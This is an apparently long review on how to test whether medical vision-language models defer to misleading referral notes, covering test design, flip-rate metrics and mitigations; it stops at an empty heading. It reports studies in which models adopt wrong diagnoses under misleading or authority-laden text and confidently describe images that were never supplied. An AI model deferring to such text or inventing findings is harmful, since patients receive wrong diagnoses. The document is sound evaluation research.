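Each case needs a reference standard that doesn't depend on the referral note or on a report by someone who had read it. Biopsy results and later scans usually qualify. Doctors rarely biopsy healthy people, so the tester also needs patients whose later scans stayed clear. For the remaining cases, a panel of radiologists can read the image without seeing the note or the original report. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, averaged the probabilities that five chest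 specialists gave for each disease, so ratings of 91, 92, 92, 100 and 100 became 95. Such an average lets the tester separate unambiguous images from equivocal ones, where following the note may be sensible.

A poor reference standard can distort the result. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* apparently took its text from the same radiology reports that software used to extract the correct answers. GPT-5 scored 83% with the text alone, 67% with the image alone and 83% with both. The model may well rely too much on text, but the shared source also gave the text an unfair advantage. Labels that software extracts from reports can also be wrong. When a radiologist checked the 240 extracted labels for MC-CXR, the chest X-ray test by Lee and colleagues, 26 needed changing.

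Private cases are better for testing than public ones, because a model may have seen public images and their answers in training. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, collected 175 published quiz questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. With the image removed, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

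### Running each image under matched conditions

The AI reads every image under the same settings, in a fresh session each time:

1. with no note;
2. with a neutral note, such as "chest X-ray, please report";
3. with a correct note, which names the disease the patient has;
4. with a misleading note;
5. with no note again, to measure random change.

The tester also submits each correct and misleading note without its image.

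The neutral note shows how much the answers change when the AI receives any text at all. It must not hint at whether the patient is ill, but it is easy to include a hint by accident. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions* gave models up to five old reports, mostly on other parts of the body, to test the effect of irrelevant history. The accuracy of one older model, LLaVA 1.5, fell from 79% to 66%, and GPT-5's fell from 86% to 84%. But the researchers used normal old reports whenever the current X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal ones whenever it was normal. One of the five was a chest X-ray report that contradicted the current X-ray. Some of the models' errors may therefore have come from following the hints in these reports.

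Giving the AI the note without the image shows which answers it can produce from text alone. Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on Gu's questions without images because it often declined to answer, which is the right response. A response that mentions the missing image but still gives an answer is not a refusal. When Felizzi and colleagues gave a model blank images, it pointed out the problem on 35 of 60 questions but still answered 29 of those 35 confidently.

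The repeated run is necessary because models give different answers to identical inputs, even at the settings meant to prevent this. In two identical runs by Felizzi and colleagues, answers differed on three of 60 questions with the real image and five of 60 with a blank one. Lee and colleagues repeated two of their misleading conditions on GPT-5.5, and the answers changed in five of 73 cases for one condition and eight of 73 for the other. They had used a general model name, which the provider can point to a new version at any time. A tester should fix the version if possible and run all the conditions within a few days, in random order.

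A reverse test keeps the note and changes the image. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The new images may simply have been harder to read, so the model also needs to be tested on them without any text.

Editing the original image avoids that problem but creates another. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used software to erase lesions from scans and photographs, then asked models questions such as "Is there a polyp?" As a control, the software erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. Gurram's main measure subtracts one rate from the other:

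evidence sensitivity gap = share answered "absent" or "refer" after erasing the lesion − share answered "absent" or "refer" after the control edit

A model that always answers "absent" scores zero, and so does one that reacts only to signs of editing. Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored between 0.27 and 0.47 and reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions as present.

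Those percentages probably overstate the models' errors. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so the software may have left traces of disease. The evidence is better for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings more strongly suggested that the erasures had worked, and the leading models still reported 45% of the erased lesions. A hospital could use edited images as a supplement, after clinicians have confirmed that the disease is no longer visible.

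### Writing the notes

A misleading note should name one wrong diagnosis that a clinician could reasonably have suspected. If the invented patient is a 58-year-old man with a lung mass, the note could read "cough and fever, likely pneumonia". The note should not describe imaging findings. Adding "shadowing at the right base on an outside film" would give the AI a second reading of the chest, which it may be reasonable to trust.

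The tester also has to decide whether to change the symptoms in the note. If the man had weight loss but the note says he had a fever, the AI has different evidence about him and should rate pneumonia as somewhat more likely. Keeping his true symptoms and changing only the doctor's suspicion gives a cleaner measure of deference to an opinion. Both versions are worth running and scoring separately.

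A second clinician should check every note. The clinician first reads the note without the image and says which disease it suggests, then looks at the image and judges whether a doctor could plausibly have suspected that disease and whether the image contradicts it. Notes often fail the plausibility check. A second radiologist reviewed 51 wrong findings for Lee and colleagues and rated 16 doubtful and four implausible. The same radiologist judged that 44 of the 51 misleading indications did not accidentally introduce another finding.

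It helps to include wrong diagnoses that vary in plausibility. In a text-only experiment, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (*The Patient Is Always Right?*, 2026) had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis that was close to the truth, unrelated to the symptoms or made up. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and never adopted an invented one. Gemma-3-27B, an open model, adopted an invented disease in half of them. Adopting a close diagnosis could reflect real uncertainty between similar diseases, but nothing in the symptoms could justify adopting an invented one.

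The wrong suspicions that a tester writes into notes may differ from the mistakes doctors make. Testers could find out whether the difference matters by separately scoring the AI on real requests in which the doctor's suspicion later proved wrong.

### Varying the wording and the sender

A doctor who writes "query pneumonia" is raising a possibility, one who writes "rule out pneumonia" is requesting a check, and one who writes "known pneumonia" is stating a fact. An AI should give "known" more weight if the hospital's records show that doctors who write it are usually right. EchoBench changed the wording and the sender's authority at once, but a tester can measure their effects separately. To measure the effect of wording, the tester changes only "query", "rule out" or "known" and keeps the disease and the sender the same. To measure the effect of authority, the tester keeps the wording and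 changes the signature from a medical student's to a consultant's.

Manoranjan and colleagues separated the effect of the suggested diagnosis from that of the patient's argument by pairing each wrong diagnosis with several styles of argument, each with its own speaker and wording. A patient who claimed a rare disease and a history of dismissal by doctors persuaded the models in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 23.2% across all styles. A control patient who disagreed without naming any disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed to the suggested diagnosis many changes that disagreement alone was enough to cause.

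Three wordings and three senders make nine combinations. Assigning these at random to 400 cases gives about 133 cases per wording and 133 per sender, which is enough to detect a large effect. Each combination gets only about 44 cases, so small differences between combinations will be hard to distinguish from chance.

In the test, the AI has to receive the note at the same point as it would in practice. Ahmed and colleagues describe a text-only experiment in which invented sources made models more likely to agree with a user if the sources came with the question, and less likely if they came after the model had answered. The wording of the AI's instructions matters too. When *Medical Context Distorts Decisions* put the same question in four styles, agreement between a model's answers ranged from 0.05 for the weakest model to 0.80 for the most consistent, with GPT-5 at 0.75, on a scale where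 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital should test with the product's own instructions and, if it can edit them, repeat some cases with the instructions reworded.

### Scoring the answers

The AI should both choose from a fixed list of diagnoses and write its normal report. The list is easy to score, but a report can mention both the mass and the possibility of pneumonia, which is much safer than mentioning pneumonia alone. Two radiologists who do not know which note the AI received record whether each report describes the true finding and whether it gives the suggested diagnosis as present, possible or absent. A keyword search will not do this reliably, because "no evidence of pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia", and a report that copies the indication into its first line will contain the suggested diagnosis whatever the AI concluded.

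Both formats should allow "uncertain" as an answer, and the instructions should say that it is acceptable. When Gu and colleagues only replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The model seems to have easily ruled out "Unknown", which left fewer plausible options. Felizzi and colleagues explicitly allowed their model to abstain, and it did so on four to six of the 60 blank images and on none of the real ones.

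Testers should count "uncertain" answers separately. Changing from "mass" to "uncertain" after a misleading note is less dangerous than changing to "pneumonia", but it still withholds a correct finding. If "uncertain" becomes as common with correct notes as with misleading ones, the AI has become more cautious without getting better at recognising a bad note.

### The rates and the break-even point

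In this invented example, an AI reads 400 cases from the image alone and gets 300 right (75%). For simplicity, it never answers "uncertain". The tester then runs all the cases twice more, once with a misleading note added to each case and once with a correct note.

| | Misleading notes | Correct notes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 5 | 40 |
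| Net change in right answers | −55 | +34 |
| Accuracy with the note | 61.25% | 83.5% |

Of the 60 answers that misleading notes turned wrong, 45 matched the suggested diagnosis. Four rates summarise the results:

switch-to-wrong rate = right answers that became wrong / all right image-only answers = 60 / 300 = 20%

note-aligned share of errors = new errors that match the suggestion / all new errors = 45 / 60 = 75%

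negative flip rate = right answers that became wrong / all cases = 60 / 400 = 15%

rescue rate = wrong answers that a correct note put right / all wrong image-only answers = 40 / 100 = 40%

The switch-to-wrong rate measures how easily the AI's right answers change to wrong ones, and the note-aligned share indicates whether the suggestion is influencing which errors it makes. The rescue rate shows whether the AI uses good notes. None of the four measures includes cases in which the AI was already wrong and a misleading note moved it to a different wrong answer. The tester should therefore also count how often the AI gives the suggested diagnosis across all 400 cases, with and without the note.

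Researchers have used the name "negative flip rate" for two different quantities. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined it for comparing an old model with its update, and divides by all cases. The formula printed in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions* divides by the cases the model first got right, using answers from the image and text together as the baseline. The results do not fit that formula. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 17% when the text contradicted the image, with a reported flip rate of 66%. If the model had kept the other 34% of its right answers, its accuracy would have been at least 28%. Dividing by all cases fits exactly, since 83 − 66 = 17, and means the model lost about 80% of its right answers instead of two-thirds. If testers publish the counts as well as the rates, readers do not have to work out which denominator was used.

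To decide whether the AI should receive notes at all, the hospital needs to weigh the gain from correct notes against the loss from misleading ones. If a share m of notes is misleading, the average change per 400 cases is 34 × (1 − m) − 55 × m. This is zero when:

m = 34 / (34 + 55) = 38%

Notes therefore raise this AI's accuracy only if fewer than about 38% of them are misleading. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error that matches the doctor's suspicion does twice as much harm as any other, the 60 new errors count as 105. Subtracting the five corrected answers leaves a net loss of 100, and the limit falls to 34 / 134, or about 25%.

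A hospital might well exceed these limits. In the Shanghai audit by Liu and colleagues, about four in five of the diseases named on request forms did not match the CT report. An ordinary unconfirmed suspicion should mislead an AI less often than a note written to mislead it, but a hospital that has not counted its misleading notes or measured their effect cannot assume that adding notes will help.

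### Separating the effect from chance

McNemar's test indicates whether a net change is larger than chance would produce. Both answers concern the same image, so the test uses only the cases in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If the note made no difference to accuracy, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. The test statistic is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that changed in one direction and c is the number that changed in the other. For misleading notes, z = (60 − 5) / √65, or 6.8, and for correct notes, z = (40 − 6) / √46, or 5.0. Values above about 2 are significant at the 5% level, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

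When there are few changes, the result can depend on which version of McNemar's test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios and found that the traditional exact test misses too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which is almost as simple. With seven changes in one direction and one in the other, the exact test gives P = 0.070 and the mid-p test gives P = 0.039.

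The tester has to apply McNemar's test to all 400 cases. Among the 300 that the AI first got right, an answer can only stay right or become wrong, so random variation alone will look like harm. Felizzi and colleagues examined a group of questions chosen because the model usually answered them correctly. They found that 99 of 100 changed answers had gone from right to wrong, which they attribute partly to how the questions were chosen.

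The neutral note and the repeated run are the right comparisons for the switch-to-wrong rate. If 9 of the 300 right answers become wrong when the tester repeats the image-only run, and 18 become wrong with the neutral note, then random variation accounts for about 3 of the 20 percentage points and the presence of any text for another 3. The remaining 14 are the effect of the misleading note's content.

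A bootstrap gives a margin of error for any of these figures. A computer draws 400 cases at random from the original 400, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the figure. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each time the computer draws a case, it should include that case's answers from every condition and every model, because a difficult image tends to be difficult in all of them. If some patients contributed several scans, the computer should draw patients instead of scans. In the invented example, the interval for the break-even point would run from roughly a quarter to a half, so 400 cases are enough to show that misleading notes do harm but not enough to settle a close decision about using notes.

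Switch rates mean little for a model that is mostly guessing. A model that guesses among 12 diagnoses gets about 33 of 400 cases right by luck. If a note merely prompts it to guess again, about 31 of those 33 answers become wrong, a switch-to-wrong rate of 92% even though the note's suggestion had no influence. A model that recognises a fifth of the cases and guesses the rest scores 27%, close to the leading commercial models in MC-CXR. Luck still accounts for a quarter of its right answers, so fresh guesses alone would produce a switch-to-wrong rate of about 23%.

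Repeating an identical run may not expose this guessing, because a model can make the same guess whenever it gets the same input. The tester can shuffle the order of the options between image-only runs and keep only the cases that the AI gets right every time. The baseline should then come from another run that wasn't used to select the cases. Yu and colleagues show the danger of reusing the same data. When they measured radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. This was largely because unlucky first readings improved on the second attempt, and the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

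### Testing clinicians together with the AI

An AI's mistake harms a patient only if the clinician accepts it, so a hospital also needs to know what happens when clinicians use the AI. Multi-reader, multi-case studies test this by having several clinicians each read many cases with and without it. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 such studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*. The typical study had five or six readers and about 160 cases. Across the studies that could be combined, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%, but half of the 34 studies had features that raised concerns about bias.

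To study deference, the researcher has to vary the accuracy of the note as well as the presence of the AI. These invented figures show the share of correct final reports in such a study:

| | Correct note | Misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 82% | 74% |
| With AI | 88% | 70% |

The misleading note lowers clinicians' accuracy by 8 percentage points when they work alone and by 18 when they use the AI, so the AI makes them easier to mislead. If only one note in ten is misleading, the AI still raises average accuracy by 5 points and would look like a success in a study that reported only the average. A third row, for an AI given the image but not the note, would show whether the harm comes from the AI's use of the note or from AI assistance in general.

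Yu and colleagues used the closest existing design, in data from the same experiment as Agarwal and colleagues. They analysed readings by 140 radiologists, who saw chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and with and without the clinical history. The histories were genuine and the AI did not read them, so the data cannot measure deference, but they do suggest why it would matter. Radiologists' estimates became less accurate when the AI gave a disease too high a probability, by about 17 points out of 100 for the most extreme overestimates. Moderate underestimates did not have this effect. An AI that defers to a misleading note produces this kind of overestimate. However, the radiologists may have done worse because cases that confuse an AI are also hard for people. To separate this explanation from the effect of the AI's advice, Yu and colleagues suggest that future studies set the AI's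 predictions artificially. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study that partly did this by giving ten readers advice from one accurate and one less accurate AI set-up on 100 chest cases.

Readers must not recognise a case from an earlier session, and Yu's data include two ways of handling this. One group of 107 radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 under each condition, and saw no case twice. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with two weeks between sessions. The second design needs fewer people because it compares each radiologist's readings of the same image. But it works badly for misleading notes, because a radiologist who sees a memorable mass labelled "likely pneumonia" in March and "likely tumour" in April will guess what the study is about. It is better to show each reader each image once and give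 different readers different notes.

Some studies leave no gap between the unassisted and assisted readings. In four of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, readers recorded an answer, saw the AI's output and then revised the answer. This may match how some products work, but the assisted reading always has the benefit of being a second look. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* also had no formal gap, but made the assisted reading equally likely to come first or second.

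The analysis has to allow for differences between readers as well as between cases. If ten readers each read 200 cases, the 2,000 readings are not independent, and adding cases cannot make up for having only three readers. One solution is a bootstrap that resamples both readers and cases. The most useful figure for a hospital may be the share of the AI's note-aligned errors that remain in the clinician's final report. If the AI makes 45 such errors and clinicians correct only five, supervision is not working.

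### Blinding and realism

Readers who know that some notes are false will distrust all of them, so the study will underestimate deference, but readers who are told nothing have not properly consented to an experiment that deceives them. A reasonable compromise is to tell them beforehand that the researchers have altered some of the clinical information, without saying what or how often, and to explain everything afterwards. An ethics committee should approve the wording. Even this warning will make readers somewhat more careful than they are at work, so the measured effect is more likely to be too small than too large.

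The share of misleading notes is similarly hard to set. If half the notes are wrong, readers will soon notice. If one in ten is wrong, a reader who gets through 200 cases sees only 20 misleading notes, so the study needs more readers. The lower share is usually worth the extra readers, because people who have learned to ignore notes cannot show how they would treat them in the clinic. An AI that starts each case afresh cannot learn to ignore notes from earlier cases, so the model-only test can use any number of misleading notes.

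Researchers also tend to include a far higher share of patients with disease than a clinic would see. On average, about half the patients in the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had cancer. This makes a study smaller and cheaper, but it can change how people read the images. Egglin and Feinstein found that radiologists' sensitivity for blood clots in the lung rose from 60% to 75% when the share of patients with clots rose from 20% to 60%. Such a study may therefore show how the AI changes readers' accuracy without predicting how accurate they will be in the clinic.

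Running the AI silently on new requests, with and without the note, avoids deception. Clinicians do not see its output, so it cannot affect their patients, and the notes contain real mistakes by doctors. But the hospital has to wait for biopsies and follow-up scans to check the AI's readings, and it learns nothing about how clinicians would respond to them.

### Faults that show in the data

Many design faults leave a recognisable pattern in the results, so a buyer can look for them in a vendor's figures.

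| Fault | What the data show |
|---|---|
| The correct answers came from reports whose authors had read the note | The AI scores almost as well from the note alone as from the note and image together |
| The AI is guessing | Neutral notes change nearly as many answers as misleading ones, and few errors match the suggestion |
| Many misleading notes are implausible | The switch-to-wrong rate rises when the tester keeps only the notes that the second clinician accepted |
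| The notes describe the image | Reports repeat the note's description, including the location |
| The provider changed the model during the test | Image-only runs from the first and last days differ more than two runs from the same day |
| The AI became more cautious in general | Wrong answers fall with misleading notes, but "uncertain" also replaces right answers with correct notes |
| Readers worked out the purpose | Misleading notes have less effect late in a session than at the start |
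| Readers remembered the cases | The second reading is better, whichever condition came second |

An average over many diseases can hide a complete failure on one. Gurram trained a small model that reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present, far fewer than the leading models. On a new set of patients, it detected none of 48 collapsed lungs. Gurram traced the failure mainly to the first stage of training, which included only four images of the condition. After retraining with more examples, the model found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients, and its main test results did not change. The main test could not have revealed either the failure or the improvement. A hospital should therefore set a minimum number of test cases for every disease it must not miss and report the results for each one.

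## Why models follow the text, and attempts to correct it

A test can show that an AI reader defers to the referral note but not why, and what might correct the problem depends on the cause. A warning in the prompt could help a model that tends to agree with doctors, but not one that can't read the X-ray. Several causes probably act together. The text is often more informative than the model's own reading of the image, models can pass many benchmarks without the image, and training can reward a model for following text. Developers have tried warnings, filters and retraining. Most of these reduce errors caused by misleading text, but hardly anyone has checked whether they also make models ignore correct notes.

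### When the text is the better evidence

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* tested eight models on whether they could classify 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% when the researchers replaced the accompanying text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. When they kept the text and replaced the X-ray instead, GPT-5 still gave the answer that matched the text 82% of the time.

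Both figures reflect the same behaviour, because in both experiments the image and the text disagreed and GPT-5 sided with the text about 82% of the time. GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone. A model that ignored the image would therefore have scored about 17% when the text pointed to the wrong answer, which is almost exactly what GPT-5 scored.

Whether this was a mistake depends on what the text contained. The paper calls it a radiology report with findings and an interpretation in one place, and the clinical indication or history in another. GPT-5 was probably following a report, which is another reader's account of the film, rather than a doctor's suspicion. An earlier study by the same group, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), put the X-rays' own radiology reports into the prompts after removing uncertain labels. And a model could hardly have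 reached the later study's 83% accuracy from notes such as "cough and fever".

Following such an account is partly rational. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% of the time from the image. If the two sources err independently, then when they disagree the odds that the text is right are:

(0.83 / 0.17) / (0.67 / 0.33) = 2.4

A reader unaware of the swap would therefore do best to side with the text, which would be right about 71% of the time. If each source gives only a yes or a no, no reader can do better than always siding with the more reliable one. This also explains why adding the image to the text did not raise GPT-5's accuracy above 83%.

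But the evidence in an image varies in strength. A careful reader would trust the report about a faint abnormality and overrule it about an obvious one, and GPT-5's score of 18% makes it very unlikely that it did this. Weaker models had more reason to follow the text. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 scored 50% from the image alone, which is chance, so the text was their only useful evidence. Llama 3.2 and MedGemma scored four or five points higher without the image.

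A hospital can't rely on a model's confidence to show whether the model has followed a misleading report. Restrepo and colleagues compared the probabilities that six open models assigned to their answers with how often those answers were right. With misleading reports, the relationship reversed for LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2, which were wrong more often when they were more confident.

The 18% figure is a poor estimate of the effect of a wrong referral note because, in the MC-CXR test, misleading indications changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones than misleading preliminary readings did.

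### Answers that don't need the image

A model may also rely on text because it can do well on tests without using the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from visual questions in 20 subject areas without telling the models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others described details of the absent images, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose absent scans, slides and skin photographs, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal or declined to answer. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could produce an alarming report.

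On six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. That ratio isn't corrected for guessing. A model that scored 60% on four-option questions with the images, and guessed without them, would still keep 42% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues got a stronger result with a small language model that couldn't process images. After training on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on new questions from the same benchmark. Many of the answers could evidently be inferred from the questions alone, so training a model on these questions rewards it for learning their wording.

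The models did worse when the researchers told them the image was missing and asked them to guess. A tester who tells a model the image is missing will therefore underestimate how much it can answer from text.

These experiments show that models can write convincing findings from text alone, but not that they do so when an image is present. Readers can't tell from the output whether a model used the image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) infers this by comparing each model's answers with and without the image. Matching answers are still ambiguous, because a model may read the image properly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it.

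Changing the image is more informative. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in X-rays from other patients. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 used the image, but changed only 48% to 54% of their initially correct answers when the correct answer reversed.

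The text alone does not explain the answers that stayed the same. One of the eight systems was a simple classifier that received the X-ray and no text, and it kept 40% of its correct answers after the same swap. The three vision-language models kept 46% to 52%. Much of the problem is therefore poor image reading, or errors in the labels, which came from radiology reports. The gap of 6 to 12 points is a better guide to the wording's effect, although the systems differ in other ways too.

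Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area where radiologists had marked the abnormality. This changed 18% to 34% of the three models' correct answers, while a patch of the same size in a corner changed 3% to 10%. The models were using the marked area, but most of their correct answers did not change when it was hidden. This may be partly because other signs of disease stayed visible in some cases.

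Better image reading should make a model less dependent on text, and the systems have plenty of room to improve. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Not every model invents findings when it is given no image; Gemma 4 declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present.

### Text that contains no evidence about the patient

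Wording can change a model's answer even when it contains no information about the patient. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, had to identify people with depression from clinical questionnaires and other records. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, was 0.15. Adding a statement that MRI data were available raised the score to 0.73 before the researchers supplied any scan. A false statement about a different type of brain scan raised it to 0.70, while a sentence about the weather lowered it to 0.06.

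Most of that jump probably came from a lower threshold. The MRI sentence made the model give depression a higher probability in both patients and healthy people. Predicting depression for everyone in this group would have given an F1 score of 0.57, so a model that rarely predicts depression can greatly improve its score just by predicting it more often. The model scored 0.73, so it also used the records to distinguish some patients from healthy people, which it could have done without the sentence. Larger models changed little.

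General medical knowledge in the prompt can have a similar effect. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, asked FundusExpert-1B, a small model for photographs of the retina, whether each image showed a haemorrhage or drusen, which are yellow deposits. The model recognised 82% of the drusen cases with no added text, 90% when the prompt included a textbook description of drusen, and 72% when it described haemorrhages instead. Each change involved only four or five images out of 50, but both were towards the disease described.

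A referral note may therefore influence a small model just by mentioning a disease or an earlier test. "Please exclude pneumonia" could make the model more likely to report pneumonia, even though the doctor has only asked a question.

### What training rewards

Developers often train report generators on old reports, written by radiologists who had usually read the referral notes. Suppose radiologists reported infection on 60% of faintly hazy films when the note suggested pneumonia, and on 40% of identical films when it did not. A model trained to predict those reports will do best by reproducing that difference. Deferring to the note is then a correct solution to the training task, so more reports of the same kind won't remove the deference.

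The size of this effect is unknown. Babcook's experiment with children's X-rays showed that a suggestive history can lead a radiologist to report extra findings, so the reports are probably biased. A developer could measure how much of this bias passes to a model by training two copies on the same images, one with reports by radiologists who saw the notes and one with reports by radiologists who did not. No one seems to have done this. Biased reports can't be the whole explanation, because language models also overweighted prior information in Laubrock's experiment, which involved no radiology.

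Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to use the image either. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Krishna Murali et al., 2026) tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with rewards for correct answers to questions about medical images. Its accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the original model's with the real image and 2.8 points higher with a blank one. With no image, it was 20 points higher, though some of that gain may come from declining fewer questions. The training seems to have taught the model more about the questions than about the images.

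Training on human approval may also lead models to follow the text, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer those that agree with them. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) cites earlier research in which this kind of training made language models more agreeable. If social deference were the main cause, however, a model should follow text less when nobody else appears to have written it.

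Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested how the presentation of a text affects whether LLaVA-Med and MedGemma follow it. They took each model's written reasoning about a medical image, changed one clinical detail, such as whether a mass was present, and returned the edited text either labelled as evidence or inserted as though the model had just written it. Both models adopted the answer implied by the edit more often when the text appeared to be their own writing. LLaVA-Med did so in 74% of cases, compared with 33% when the text was labelled as evidence, and MedGemma did so in 62%, compared with 56%.

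Social cues had some effect on MedGemma. It changed 56% of its answers when the labelled version included an instruction to trust the evidence, and 47% when that instruction was removed. It also changed 46% of its answers when the text was attributed to a senior radiologist, and 43% when it was attributed to a medical student. Neither the instruction nor the author's seniority clearly affected LLaVA-Med.

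These results make it unlikely that a simple tendency to please users is the main cause, at least in two small models. Training on human approval could still be a cause, since it might teach a model to rely on all text in its prompt, whoever wrote it. The edited text was also a description of the image, which deserves more trust than a doctor's suspicion.

The experiment suggests a particular danger for models that draft reports. If a draft begins by restating the note's suspicion as a finding, the rest of the report may follow that statement more closely than it would have followed the note, because the statement is now part of the model's own writing. Nobody has tested this with referral notes. MedGemma did change fewer answers when it had the image, 56% compared with 68% when Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey rectangle.

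### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. In the evaluation that RSNA described, Dietrich and colleagues added misleading prompts to 400 four-option questions in the style of radiology board exams. The results are averages over ten models.

| Prompt | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
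| Suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

With misleading prompts, the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the image questions, so the prompts steered them towards wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Dietrich suspects that training rewards models for following confident phrasing, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

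The researchers tried two corrections. In a "bias audit," they told the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering, which raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. In the other, they showed the model one example of a misleading prompt that led to a wrong answer and told it to avoid the same error. This raised accuracy by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 on image questions.

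Neither correction restored the original accuracy. If the gains apply to the average of the three misleading prompts, accuracy on image questions rose to about 32% with the audit and about 41% with the worked example. A model that rejected the suggested option and guessed among the other three would score 33%, so the audit's gain doesn't prove that the models used the image. The worked example may also have taught them that hints are usually wrong. RSNA doesn't describe a test with correct hints, which would have revealed this.

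Milder instructions have had less effect. Telling models to prioritise the image over the report made no meaningful difference in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions*. A firmer instruction reduced wrong switches in the MC-CXR pilot, but the pilot also did not test it on correct text.

### Filtering the prompt

Another approach is to remove the persuasive part of the text. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, developed a two-stage prompt called VIPER. The model first filters out content that isn't evidence, such as appeals to authority, then answers from the image in a fixed format. The researchers tested it on questions each model had first answered correctly, applying seven kinds of pressure to change the answer.

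On average, VIPER reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned by 15 percentage points. It did better than telling models to reason step by step, giving them a role to play or reminding them to use the image. Still, models using VIPER kept only 42% of their correct answers under pressure. The pressure always pointed away from a correct answer, so a model that ignored every user would have scored perfectly.

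Filtering a referral note is harder than filtering an argument. "I am the consultant and I insist" is clearly not evidence, but "likely pneumonia" may reflect what the doctor heard through a stethoscope and did not write down. In the earlier invented example, that phrase had a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A filter that kept the cough and fever but deleted the suspected diagnosis would lose that information. It might also do little for a model like LLaVA-Med, which followed text regardless of its author's seniority.

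In *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the text and requiring different kinds of clinical evidence to agree before the model gives a diagnosis. In the invented case of the 58-year-old man, such a system should withhold "pneumonia", because a sharply edged mass does not fit that diagnosis. But it might also withhold correct diagnoses when the note is vague or the abnormality is faint, so a tester would need to count those cases too.

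### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to describe the image before it answers may not make it look at the image, because the description itself can include the error. Park and Park outlined the true abnormality in 100 retinal photographs and added a short statement of the diagnosis.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 58% |
| Photograph with outline | 75% |
| Outline and correct statement | 85% |
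| Outline and false statement | 46% |
| Outline, false statement and a request to describe the lesions step by step | 36% |

With the last prompt, the model recognised only 4 of the 50 haemorrhages. Park and Park think it wrote descriptions that fitted the false statement. That would agree with Bhowal and colleagues' finding that models readily follow words in their own reasoning. But this was a single model with about a billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and the last two rows differ by only ten photographs. Park and Park did not try step-by-step reasoning with the correct statement, so it may have helped there.

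Models trained to reason may behave differently. In Dietrich's evaluation, misleading prompts disproportionately harmed models without such training on the image questions. Telling a model to think step by step is therefore not a substitute for using a model that reasons well, and results from one should not be applied to the other.

### Retraining on look-alike images

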